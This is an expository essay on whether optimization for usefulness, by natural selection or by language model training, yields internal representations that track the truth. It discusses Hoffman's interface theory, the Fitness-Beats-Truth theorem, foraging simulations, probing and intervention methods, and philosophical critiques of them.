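# Does optimizing for usefulness produce internal representations that track the truth?

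## What would it mean for an internal representation to track the truth?

Animals and artificial neural networks both have internal states that vary with the world outside them. Certain cells in a toad's visual system fire when something small and dark moves nearby, and the numbers inside a language model change depending on whether a sentence is about one apple or several. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists call many such states representations. It is not obvious that these representations should be accurate, because the processes that produce them don't test for accuracy. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and machine training favors whatever improves a score.

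In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva asks whether an agent optimized for performance by either process ends up reflecting the structure of the world, or whether it can perform just as well with distorted or compressed internal states. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) defend the first answer in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with the example of an investor who cares only about profit but needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash conclude from simulations that selection routinely drives accurate perception to extinction. The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem later put this view in mathematical form. Part of the disagreement is about what "accurate" means.

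### How selection and training shape internal states

Individuals of a species differ in how their eyes and brains respond to the same surroundings. Some of these differences are inherited, and those that guide better behavior become more common. Dragonflies, for instance, find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarized light, which water reflects strongly. This response spread because it usually led to water, but oil slicks and shiny tombstones also reflect such light, and dragonflies lay eggs on them, where the eggs die.

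Evolutionary game theory models selection with one equation. The share $x_i$ of a population that uses strategy $i$ changes at the rate $\dot{x}_i = x_i(f_i - \varphi)$, where $f_i$ is the strategy's average payoff and $\varphi$ is the average payoff across the population, both measured in reproductive success. Accuracy has no term of its own, so it can matter only through its effect on $f_i$.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. Researchers look for representations in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

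Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts each of the model's weights (its permanent internal settings) slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. In a later phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

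In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the first phase of training puts direct pressure on a model to produce plausible continuations, not to represent the world or the truth. They also compare training with natural selection. Mutations are random and gradient descent is not, but they think what matters for the comparison is that training and natural selection both retain what works.

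Some skeptics go further and infer from the training objective that a language model cannot be sensitive to truth, since all it does is predict words. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching the goal. They argue that telling truth from falsehood might be a very good way to predict words. But the benefit might not justify the effort, and they cite models of evolution in which forming accurate beliefs brings no advantage. They leave the question to experiment.

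### Four things that "tracking the truth" can mean

Consider an animal that lives beside a pond whose level runs from 0 to 100. It does best at around 50. Much lower and it goes thirsty; much higher and it drowns. Suppose also that the animal can have only four percepts, which it experiences as colors. An encoding is the fixed rule that decides which color each water level produces. Hoffman and colleagues use a set-up of this kind to contrast a realist strategy, whose encoding preserves some structure of the world (here the order of the levels), with an interface strategy, whose encoding groups levels by payoff. With bands that make every color equally common, the two look like this:

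| Percept | Levels under the realist strategy | Levels under the interface strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 to 25 | 0 to 12.5 and 87.5 to 100 |
| Yellow | 25 to 50 | 12.5 to 25 and 75 to 87.5 |
| Green | 50 to 75 | 25 to 37.5 and 62.5 to 75 |
| Blue | 75 to 100 | 37.5 to 62.5 |

A realist animal that sees green knows the level is between 50 and 75, so 62.5 is a good guess. It learns much less about its payoff, because green covers payoffs from nearly the best possible down to rather poor ones, and yellow covers exactly the same range. For the interface animal, blue always means a high payoff and red always means a low one.

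But seeing a color doesn't help the interface animal estimate the quantity of water. Each color covers levels that lie symmetrically around 50, so if all levels are equally likely, the animal's best guess is always 50. The typical (root-mean-square) error of that guess is about 29 points, the same as for an animal with its eyes shut. The realist animal's error is about 7. So a percept can be entirely reliable about payoff without indicating whether there is too much water or too little. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, a study of how nervous systems should divide their limited resources, uses salt to illustrate the practical difficulty that knowing the payoff is bad doesn't help an organism decide what to do.

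The interface percepts still carry real information about fitness, so it would be wrong to call them false. *Objects of consciousness*, another statement of the interface theory, allows that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality. Whether the interface animal tracks the truth depends on which of several standards we apply.

**Keeping different states apart.** Four colors cannot give each of a hundred water levels its own percept, so Dalla Riva defines a weaker standard, ecological veridicality. Two world states are separated if they have different values in some of the animal's tasks, provided those tasks have positive weight among all the tasks it faces. An ecologically veridical encoding never merges separated states. If the animal's only task is to judge how good the pond is, levels 10 and 90 have the same value, so it can merge them without error. If it must also decide whether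 to dig for water or climb to higher ground, merging them becomes an error, although nothing inside the animal has changed. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies the idea to text, where training separates two states of the world only if they lead to different next-token probabilities in some of the training contexts.

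**Preserving structure.** An encoding can distinguish every level and still lose the relations between levels. If each whole-number level has an arbitrary name, the names for 40 and 41 don't show that they are neighbors. The realist strategy, by contrast, merges many levels but keeps their order. Goldstein and Levinstein compare a representation that preserves structure to a map, on which distances between symbols mirror distances on the ground. They add that mirroring alone probably doesn't determine what a state is about, since different things can share a structure. For example, a scale from 0 to 100 would fit temperature as well as water level.

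There is also a dispute over which structure a representation should preserve. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts two views of world models, which are internal states and operations that mirror an environment and how it changes. On the realist view, a world model should match a single structure that nature has independently of any observer. On the pragmatist view, it need only capture what the system's tasks require, so a bat and a bee can have different world models without either being more correct.

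Tracking the truth could mean holding calibrated credences, or degrees of belief. Credences are calibrated if, for example, things an agent thinks are 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing language models on cases with known chances. If an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, the model's credence that a random draw is purple should be 0.4.

An animal can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell drought from flood. The interface animal achieves this by giving the two even odds when it sees red. Accuracy measures such as the Brier score distinguish it from an animal that can tell which it faces. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the score as a payment, in which someone who announces credence $x$ in a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it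 is false. Even odds on "this is a drought" always earn 75 cents. The realist animal sees red only when the water is low, so it can be certain of drought and earn the full dollar.

**Representing statements as true or false.** A system can perceive a pond without judging whether the sentence "The pond is over half full" is true. Language models process sentences, so it makes sense to ask whether they represent those sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to write. The probability of a next word is not such a tag, because a word can be likely simply because people often write it.

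This demand is special because it holds a representation to the standard of truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) states the common philosophical view that an untrue belief is defective, however useful it is to the believer. We would also expect some consistency. A model that tags the sentence about the pond as true should tag its negation as false, and it should tag sentences about capital cities in the same way.

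In the simplest picture, each sentence is a point in a space whose dimensions are the model's activations, with true sentences toward one side and false ones toward the other. A truth direction is the line along which the two groups separate. Real models have thousands of dimensions and may not separate true and false sentences so neatly.

### When does a state count as a representation?

All four demands presuppose that the animal or model has representations. Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding proposes a stricter account, in which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions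 as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

An example from Levinstein and Herrmann shows why a representation can carry information about the truth without tracking it. A forecaster of stock prices relies entirely on the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall, and the forecasts are excellent. The uncle's advice therefore contains accurate information about prices, but the uncle does not use it, because he believes his own predictions and buys stocks based on them. A researcher who extracts accurate answers from a network's activations may likewise be extracting information that the network does not use.

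Information also cannot account for error. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states depend on the scene just as closely as anyone else's, so a measure of information alone would not detect the error. We can call the states mistaken only by looking at what the person does with them. On Harding's account, a state is incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property the input lacks.

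If a damaged receptor makes the pond animal see blue at level 95, the animal settles in and drowns, and the misrepresentation explains why. But if the interface animal sees red at 95 and starts digging for water, its percept is correct, because red indicates a bad level and 95 is a bad level. Its mistake is treating red as a sign of drought.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, the possibility of error, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That may be right for representation in general, but a question about truth seems to need the condition, since a state that could not be false would not be tracking anything.

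### What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a network's input from the network's activations. To build one for truth, they label many statements true or false, record a model's activations as it processes each one, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. They then test the probe on statements that were not used to train it.

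A probe's success shows that the activations carry information about the label, and Harding explains how much. The uncertainty about the label is $H(Z)$ before anyone looks at the activations $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ afterward. The information is the difference, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so $H(Z)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. If half the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.3 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label.

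A probe's failure proves less than its success, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot decode. In Baker and colleagues' example, the retina's signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but a simple linear decoder cannot extract it.

Even a successful probe may not show that the network represents truth. The probe may have found a confounder, some other property that went along with truth in the test statements. Or it may be computing the answer itself. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this worry about a network trained on a board game, where a powerful probe might recover the list of moves and compute the position even if the network never did. Likewise, a probe that found a record of rainfall in the pond animal's brain could learn to calculate the water level from it, even if the animal had no state for the level.

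Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing the state and watching the output, which is called a causal intervention. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such a test for grammatical number. After "I ate these," a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple." If researchers edit the activations that seem to mark "these" as plural so that they mark it as singular, and "apple" becomes more likely, they have good evidence that the model was relying on those activations.

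It is difficult, however, to edit only one kind of information, because the same activations usually carry information about many things. Harding's example is a model that must choose the verb in "The man with the children waves at us." It may need to represent both which nouns are singular and how the sentence fits together. An edit meant to erase number might also damage the representation of sentence structure, so a worse answer would not show which of the two the model had been using. A successful edit also doesn't rule out a confounder. If a model relies on whether a claim is widely believed, editing its representation of that will change its answers about what is true.

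Even if an internal state passes these tests, what the model writes may not match it. Information that a model holds and uses but does not report is called latent knowledge, and getting the model to report it is the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem. Levinstein and Herrmann think a working lie detector would be useful for work on this problem, among other research programs.

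## Why might selection favor perception that hides the truth?

Vision scientists broadly agree that natural selection has made human perception accurate in ordinary conditions. They argue that ancestors who saw the world more accurately had an edge, and that we inherited their eyes and brains. The neuroscientist David Marr made an exception for simpler animals. He thought that a housefly computes just a few quantities that steer its flight, and that a frog detects small, moving black spots rather than flies. But he believed that vision had gradually evolved toward describing the real surfaces of things. Hoffman and colleagues doubt that humans differ from other animals in this way. According to their interface theory, perception in every species guides useful action without showing what the world is like.

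### The desktop and the beer bottle

The interface theory takes its name from the computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the upper right corner of the screen, but the file itself isn't blue, rectangular, or in the corner of the machine. The icon is useful because dragging it to the trash deletes the file. Someone who had to edit a photo by manipulating voltages would get very little done, so the interface helps partly by hiding how the computer works. Hoffman and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect, since folders on a screen do mirror the real folder hierarchy in the machine. They want critics to judge the theory by its formal definitions instead. Under these definitions, an interface strategy can be almost any encoding, including a realist one, so selection could in principle have produced a realist strategy.

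One of their examples is the jewel beetle, an Australian species that the column *Perception Deception* identifies as *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Males find females by looking for their glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases. This rule worked well while only females fitted it. When people began throwing away beer bottles that were also glossy, dimpled and brown, the males swarmed the bottles and ignored the females, and the species nearly died out. Similarly, gull chicks prefer red disks on cardboard to their mothers, and frogs starve among heaps of edible flies that don't move.

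These cases show that selection often leaves animals relying on a simple cue, but not that they misperceive it. The bottles were glossy, dimpled and brown, so a beetle could have seen all three properties correctly and still made its mistake. Hoffman and colleagues use mathematical models to support their stronger claim, that selection works against perception that preserves the world's structure. They conclude that accurate perception escapes extinction only if payoff varies monotonically with the true quantity, always rising or always falling as the quantity grows. They expect this to be rare because bodies need water, salt and much else to stay within limits.

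### A foraging game with one cue

Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs the simplest of these models on the way to criticizing what Hoffman and colleagues infer from it. We can picture an animal that eats bananas. Each banana has one visible cue, its color, which can take any value from 0 (green) through 0.5 (yellow) to 1 (black), all equally likely. The game then runs as follows:

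1. The animal comes across three bananas.
2. Its visual system turns each cue into one of four signals, Red, Yellow, Green or Blue, by a fixed encoding. These are the animal's percepts, and they are only labels, so a yellow banana need not produce Yellow.
3. The animal takes the banana with the highest-ranking percept, in the order Blue, Green, Yellow, Red. If there is a tie, it chooses at random.
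4. It receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends only on the cue of the banana it took.

If the payoff equals the cue, blacker is always better, and the best possible encoding is a realist one, in which each percept covers a single band of cues and higher bands get higher-ranking percepts. Suppose instead that the payoff is a bell curve, with a peak of 1 at a cue of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The table gives the expected payoffs Martínez calculates for the best encodings, and adds those of an animal that chooses blindly and of one that sees every cue exactly.

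| | Payoff equals the cue | Bell-shaped payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing blindly | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Best realist encoding | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Best interface encoding | no better than the realist | 0.67 |
| Seeing every cue exactly | 0.75 | 0.69 |

With only four percepts, the interface animal does almost as well under the bell curve as an animal with perfect sight. It reserves Blue for a narrow range around 0.5 and gives every other percept two bands, one on each side of that range. The realist animal can't do this because Blue ranks highest, so it has to cover the peak and everything to the right of it. The realist animal therefore takes a black banana with a cue of 1, which is worth almost nothing, over one with a cue of 0.3, which is worth 0.41.

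Most of the gap between 0.48 and 0.67, however, comes from the rule for choosing, not the encoding. The game requires the animal to prefer the percept that stands for the highest cues. A realist encoding does much better if the animal can rank the percepts in any order. For example, if the four bands run from 0 to 0.23, 0.23 to 0.38, 0.38 to 0.66 and 0.66 to 1, an animal that prefers the third band, then the second, the fourth and the first, earns about 0.65. The interface strategy still wins, but by 0.02 instead of 0.20.

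### What accuracy costs

In earlier simulations, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010, *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*) gave realist animals this freedom to choose. They also reduced every animal's fitness for using information, reasoning that gathering and processing it takes time and energy.

Their simplest game has three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent, which sees the exact amounts, competes for them with a "simple" agent, which sees only green for amounts above some threshold and red for the rest. The simple agent picks first, because seeing less takes less time. Each agent's score then drops by a fixed amount for every bit of information it uses (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The simple agent needs one bit per territory and the truth agent needs about 6.6.

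The simple agents drove the truth agents to extinction at most thresholds. Truth won only when gathering information reduced an agent's payoff very little and the threshold was poor. The simple agent's head start matters a great deal, because it picks its territory first. At the best threshold, 58, the paper's formulas have the simple agent winning even if gathering information doesn't reduce payoffs at all. It averages about 70 units when it picks first. An agent with exact sight would average about 75 if it picked first, but the truth agent has to choose from the territories that remain.

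This first game shows that an agent that perceives part of the truth can do better than one that perceives all of it. It isn't evidence for interface strategies, because the simple agent's two colors preserve the order of the amounts. Extra detail may stop helping even when there is no penalty for perceiving it. In a related game with two resources per territory, agents with evenly spaced thresholds gained nothing from having more than ten.

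To test interface strategies, Mark and colleagues changed the payoff to a bell curve that peaks at 50 units and had three kinds of agent compete. The truth agent saw exact amounts. The realist and interface agents saw only three colors, assigned by a realist encoding and an interface encoding respectively. The realist agent could prefer its middle color. All three agents lost some payoff for the information they perceived and for storing how much each percept was worth. The table gives their average payoffs against an interface opponent, first without these deductions and then with them set at a rate that takes 10% of the truth agent's average payoff.

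| Agent | Free information | Costly information |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (exact amounts) | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Interface, three colors | 61.77 | 61.38 |
| Realist, three colors | 59.05 | 58.66 |

The truth agents took over the population when the payoff deduction for information was zero or close to it. Once the deduction passed a threshold of a little over 4%, the interface agents took over instead. The realist agents died out whenever they competed with interface agents. The threshold was lower in more complicated worlds, falling to 2.8% with thirty territories and to 0.5% with thirty resources in each of three territories.

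Exact perception lost in these simulations because of the penalties on agents for perceiving and storing information, not because it misled them. Mark and colleagues set the penalty for storage at a tenth of the penalty for perception, but the truth agent has to store a separate payoff for each of a hundred amounts, which accounts for about three quarters of its total penalty. An animal that could summarize the bell curve by its peak and width would incur a much smaller penalty. The contest between the realist and interface agents is a fairer test of the interface theory, since both incur exactly the same penalties. The interface agent's advantage there is about 5%, which is plenty for selection to act on but falls far short of showing that realist perception is useless.

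Mark and colleagues write that selection can drive truthful perception to extinction, but they don't claim that it always does. They point out that their environments never change and their agents never learn.

They also chose the competing strategies, which leaves open whether an interface strategy would arise on its own. Hoffman and colleagues describe a later experiment by Mark that addresses this. Simulated robots collected soda cans on a grid whose squares each held 0 to 10 cans. The payoffs for 0 through 10 cans were, in order, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot saw each square only as red or green, and eleven of its genes determined which color went with each number of cans, so there were 2,048 possible encodings. The first generation had random genes, and the robots that scored best were the most likely to become parents.

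After 500 generations there were many skilled foragers, and all of them grouped the squares in the same way. They saw one color for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for 2 to 8. Squares of the first color were worth 0.5 points on average, and squares of the second were worth 6.6. A realist division into 0 to 5 and 6 to 10 cans would have given averages of 4.8 and 3.8, so the colors would hardly have helped a robot decide where to forage. This is good evidence that selection can find an interface strategy on its own when organisms have very few percepts and use them for a single purpose, though models with several tasks or cues can give a different result.

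### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Simulations depend on their settings, so Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, looked for a result that holds more generally. Their model has these parts:

- **World:** a set $W$ of possible states. Each state $w$ has a prior probability $\mu(w)$, which is how likely it is before the animal looks.
- **Percepts:** a finite set $X$. The likelihood $P(x \mid w)$ is the probability that state $w$ produces percept $x$.
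- **Payoff:** a number $f(w) \ge 0$ for each state.

(If the world has a continuous range of states, probability densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums.) The animal senses several territories, each through one percept, and has to choose among them. It can work out how likely each state is given a percept by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid w)\,\mu(w)}{P(x)}$$

The theorem compares two ways of using these posterior probabilities. The truth strategy finds the likeliest state behind each percept, $w_x$, and picks the percept for which $f(w_x)$ is highest. In other words, it makes its best guess about the world and then acts as if the guess were correct. The fitness-only strategy never settles on a state. It calculates the expected payoff of each percept,

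$$F(x) = \sum_{w} f(w)\,P(w \mid x),$$

and picks the percept for which this is highest. The two strategies share the same encoding and the same knowledge, and they differ only in how they choose.

Useful perception can differ from accurate perception. Suppose there are three states and an animal must choose between a territory that produces percept A and one that produces percept B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
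|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability given A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability given B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The most likely state behind A is state 1, which is worth 5, and the most likely state behind B is state 2, which is worth 4, so the truth strategy chooses A. But the expected payoff of A is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 0 = 3.2$, and that of B is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 3.7$. The fitness-only strategy chooses B and earns half a point more on average. The truth strategy does worse because it treats state 1 as certain when its probability is only 40%, and so ignores the 30% chance that A is worth nothing.

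Prakash and colleagues give a similar example with three foods, in which an animal using the truth strategy chooses an expected payoff of 5 over one of 6.6. The animal ignores a rare food worth 20 because that food is never the likeliest explanation of what it senses.

When both strategies face the same options, the truth strategy can never have the higher expected payoff, since fitness-only maximizes that quantity by definition. The theorem is about how often fitness-only comes out strictly ahead in evolutionary competition. Over all possible payoff functions and priors, it puts the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth at no less than

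$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of percepts. Strict domination means that fitness-only agents earn at least as much as truth agents against either kind of opponent, and more against at least one kind. In a very large population they will then eventually drive the truth agents to extinction. The bound is 0.5 for five percepts, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for a hundred and one, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. For three percepts it is 0 and for two it is negative, so it guarantees nothing about a case as small as the one with A and B.

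The proof depends on whether the two strategies have the same favorite percept. Fitness-only does strictly better if the favorites differ, but may not dominate if they coincide, since both agents then want the same territory. With $n$ percepts, Prakash and colleagues count $n$ ways for the favorites to coincide and $n(n-1)/2$ ways to pair up territories. They take the ratio, $2/(n-1)$, as the probability of coincidence and subtract it from 1 to get the bound.

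This count treats the two favorites as unrelated. That is reasonable if payoffs vary so irregularly that the payoff of the likeliest state doesn't help predict the average payoff of the states around it. It is less reasonable if similar states have similar payoffs, or if percepts leave little doubt about the state of the world. In the extreme case, where only one state can produce each percept, the likeliest state is always the true one, and the strategies make identical choices however many percepts there are. The bound therefore depends on irregular payoffs and ambiguous percepts, and it doesn't predict the outcome for any particular animal.

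The abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), also makes the claim conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. Critics dispute whether committing to the single likeliest state is a fair model of accurate perception, but the small case does show that this strategy is flawed because it discards the animal's uncertainty before the animal acts.

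### How often payoffs preserve structure

The theorem compares two ways of choosing while holding the encoding fixed. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a companion paper by Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), returns to the question of whether percepts preserve the world's structure. It argues that selection shapes perception only through payoffs. Selection can therefore favor percepts that preserve some structure of the world if the payoff function preserves it, but if the payoff function scrambles that structure, selection will favor percepts that scramble it in the same way.

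Payoffs depend on the species, its condition and the kind of action, as well as on the state of the world. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person, and they don't help either one find a mate. Once we fix the species, condition and action, a payoff function assigns one of $m$ payoff values to each of $n$ world states, so there are $m^n$ such functions. The paper excludes those that never reach the highest payoff, because no strategy could do really well under them. That leaves $m^n - (m-1)^n$ functions.

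A payoff function preserves the order of quantities, such as amounts of water or levels of sound, if it never changes direction as the quantity grows. With three states and three payoff values, 11 of the 19 remaining functions qualify. With ten of each, only about 1 in 67,000 qualifies. Prakash and colleagues prove that the share goes to zero as the number of states grows, whether the number of payoff values stays fixed or grows at the same rate.

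They prove similar results for three other kinds of structure:

- **Rearrangements**, such as swapping objects around, which underlie our perception of symmetry.
- **Cycles**, such as the positions of a turning dial. With twelve positions and twelve payoff values, just 12 functions preserve the cycle, and the full list has about 5.8 trillion.
- **Events and their probabilities.** Here a payoff function preserves structure if the probabilities of payoffs carry information about the probabilities of events in the world. For most such structures, the share of functions that do this also goes to zero.

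From this they conclude that the probability of perceiving any of these structures veridically is zero.

That conclusion depends on giving every payoff function the same weight. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice and doubt that anyone could show why natural selection should favor some functions over others. But equal weights make every kind of orderly function rare. Functions that rise to a single peak and then fall, like the bell curves in the foraging games, also make up a vanishing share of the total. Most of the functions counted look like noise, assigning unrelated payoffs to 40 and 41 units of water. Real payoffs are presumably smoother than that, so the count is poor evidence of how often a real payoff rises steadily with a real quantity.

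The biological examples are better evidence on that point. Too little or too much oxygen can kill a person, and ultraviolet light and blood sugar are also harmful at both extremes. These examples are good evidence that many payoffs are not monotonic, but not that nearly all of them are.

Someone might also object that a payoff function could nearly preserve a structure in the world, and that selection would then make perception nearly veridical. The paper's answer is that such a function would come just as close to preserving countless structures the world doesn't have, so selection would not favor the real one.

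### Space, time and objects as an interface

Hoffman and colleagues conclude from these results that our perceptions lack the vocabulary to describe the world correctly. This claim goes much further than saying that animals sometimes misjudge quantities. In an ordinary illusion, a perception is wrong but a correct description is still possible. If a stick in water looks bent, we can still say truly that it is straight. According to their interface theory, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are the icons on it. Just as no statement about the shapes and positions of icons could describe a computer's circuits, no statement about objects in space could describe reality as it is apart from us.

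The results on cycles matter here because our perception of space depends on rotations and shifts. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash and colleagues infer that natural selection has not shaped us to perceive the geometry of space as it really is. They compare objects to temporary data structures that we create when we look and discard when we look away. They describe a man with synesthesia, a condition in which one sense triggers another, who felt shapes in his hands whenever he tasted something. Mint felt like tall, cool columns of glass. They think the objects the rest of us see are no truer to reality than those columns.

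This conclusion goes well beyond the models. Every foraging game is set in a world with real territories and real amounts of food. The games show that an animal may do well to scramble the order of those amounts, which isn't evidence that the amounts don't exist.

Experiments on the senses also seem to count against the theory. For example, perceived loudness rises steadily with the amplitude of a sound, so hearing apparently preserves the order of a physical quantity. Prakash and colleagues answer that people use their own perceptions and concepts to read and interpret the instruments that measure amplitude. On their account, the experiment compares one human measurement with another rather than with the world itself.

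They give a similar answer to the worry that the theory undermines itself by relying on evolutionary biology, which is about physical objects such as organisms and DNA. They say that their argument depends only on the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, and that this process could operate in a world whose contents are nothing like organisms as we perceive them.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that we should still take our perceptions seriously, because selection has tuned them to keep us alive. They imagine a critic who asks why, if a rattlesnake is only an icon, they don't pick it up. They reply that they wouldn't carelessly drag a file's blue, rectangular icon to the trash either, because they could lose hours of work, even though the file itself isn't blue or rectangular. Similarly, they think we should take the sight of a snake seriously, but that it doesn't follow that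 anything in the objective world is long and brown.

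## Does the theorem show that evolved perception is false?

The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem compares two rules for choosing a territory. The interface theory makes a much broader claim about whether perception shows us anything of the world as it is. Deriving that claim from the theorem requires extra assumptions, and critics have attacked most of them.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) dismisses the theorem's basic result as circular, arguing that evolution favors whatever improves fitness. The objection has some merit, since by definition no strategy can have a higher expected payoff than the fitness-only strategy. The interesting questions are why the truth strategy falls short and whether accurate perception must have the same weakness.

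### What the truth strategy throws away

In the earlier example with three states, the truth strategy chose territory A because its most likely state was worth 5, and it lost half a point on average by doing so. An animal that instead keeps all its credences about the world can multiply its credence in each state by that state's payoff and add up the results for each territory. It gets 3.2 for A and 3.7 for B, so it chooses B.

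This is the same calculation the fitness-only animal makes. The formula for expected payoff includes the animal's credences about the world, $P(w \mid x)$, so an animal that keeps its full credences and maximizes expected payoff will make the same choices as the fitness-only animal in every case the theorem covers. Selection therefore can't favor either over the other.

The truth strategy isn't even the more accurate of the two if we judge accuracy by credences. Suppose we pay an animal a dollar minus the Brier score of its credence that A is in state 1. The truth strategy treats state 1 as certain, which earns 40 cents on average, while reporting the correct credence of 0.4 earns 76 cents.

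Prakash and colleagues chose the most likely state because it gives the best chance of naming the true one, and because they regard this as the standard approach in vision science. They acknowledge that other ways of penalizing errors lead to other estimates. Picking the most likely state is best when all wrong answers are equally bad, as in a guessing contest, but it is a poor rule for an animal that could end up with 5 points or none.

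Worden (2024) comes close to this objection in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, observing that the truth strategy uses the peaks of a probability distribution while the fitness-only strategy averages over the whole distribution. Worden also points out that each animal in the theorem makes only one simple choice, so it could use a shortcut instead of a model of the world.

That second point helps Hoffman's side. A fitness-only animal could inherit the numbers 3.2 for A and 3.7 for B and have no credences about states. It would choose as well as the animal with full credences, and it might use less energy. So the theorem does not settle whether evolved animals represent the world.

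### Accurate about what?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that the winners in Hoffman's simulations also perceive accurately. He and Hoffman debated this in 2015 and 2019. In Leiter Reports' *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, Cohen wrote that the simulations pit one kind of accurate representation against another. The realist animal represents amounts of food, and the interface animal represents payoffs. The interface animal wins because the game scores animals by payoff, and more food doesn't always bring a larger payoff.

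Hoffman's answer and the argument that followed appeared in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*. Hoffman said that payoffs are not features of the world in the relevant sense, because they would cease to exist if the organism did. Cohen replied that the fact that he has a hand also depends on an organism, yet he can see it.

They also disagreed about whether we must know what a percept means before we can call it accurate. A dragonfly's percept over an oil slick is correct if it means "polarized light here" but wrong if it means "water here." Hoffman thought we could judge accuracy without knowing the meaning. A logician knows that "p or q, therefore p" is a fallacy without knowing what p and q stand for, and engineers can correct errors in a message without knowing its content.

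Cohen answered that even a measure of information depends on which differences we decide to count. In the signal "one if by land, two if by sea," all sea routes count as the same. The same problem arises with the can-collecting robots, where squares with 4 and 6 cans are both worth 9 points, so we could count them as different states or as the same one. The robots' colors are a good guide to payoffs but a poor guide to numbers of cans, and nothing in the game determines which of these the colors are about. Another commenter added that information theory measures how noisy a channel is, which is separate from accuracy, since a person on a bad phone line may still be telling the truth.

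The last disagreement was over how much structure accurate perception has to preserve. Cohen had complained that Hoffman required a percept to be identical to the thing perceived. Hoffman said he required only a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. Cohen thought even this was too strict if it meant preserving all structure. Physically different lights can look the same color, and we can't see very small differences in size, but few people conclude that vision fails to represent color or size. Hoffman replied that his mathematics covers worlds with any number of structures and any degree of resolution, and that payoff functions almost never preserve those structures. Cohen ended by saying that the rarity of homomorphisms doesn't make accurate perception rare if accurate perception doesn't require one.

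Cohen is right that the pond animal's red percept is correct whenever the water level is bad, and Hoffman is right that the percept leaves out whether the level is too high or too low. But a percept can leave something out without being false. To show that our perceptions of space and objects are false, Hoffman would have to show that they attribute to the world something it lacks, and that requires an account of what those perceptions mean.

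### Truth about relations

A percept might also be true of how things are related without resembling any of them. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, agrees with Hoffman that the brain activity involved in seeing a car is nothing like a car. But he describes three ways in which perception could still be truthful:

- **Categories.** The same kind of thing reliably produces the same percept, as when we recognize a familiar face despite changes in its appearance.
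- **Similarities.** Things that are more alike produce percepts that are more alike. Two shades of yellow look closer to each other than either does to green.
- **Causes.** Relations of cause and effect among percepts match those among the things perceived. Someone can correctly take lightning to cause thunder while having no idea what either really is.

Edelman conjectures that selection favors the second kind. A new sense probably starts out insensitive, so even a large change in the stimulus barely changes the response. If the sense is worth having, selection makes it more sensitive, until small changes in the stimulus produce small changes in the response. Any smooth mapping of this sort preserves similarities among things that are fairly close together, but Edelman doesn't expect it to do so for things far apart, such as orange and blue.

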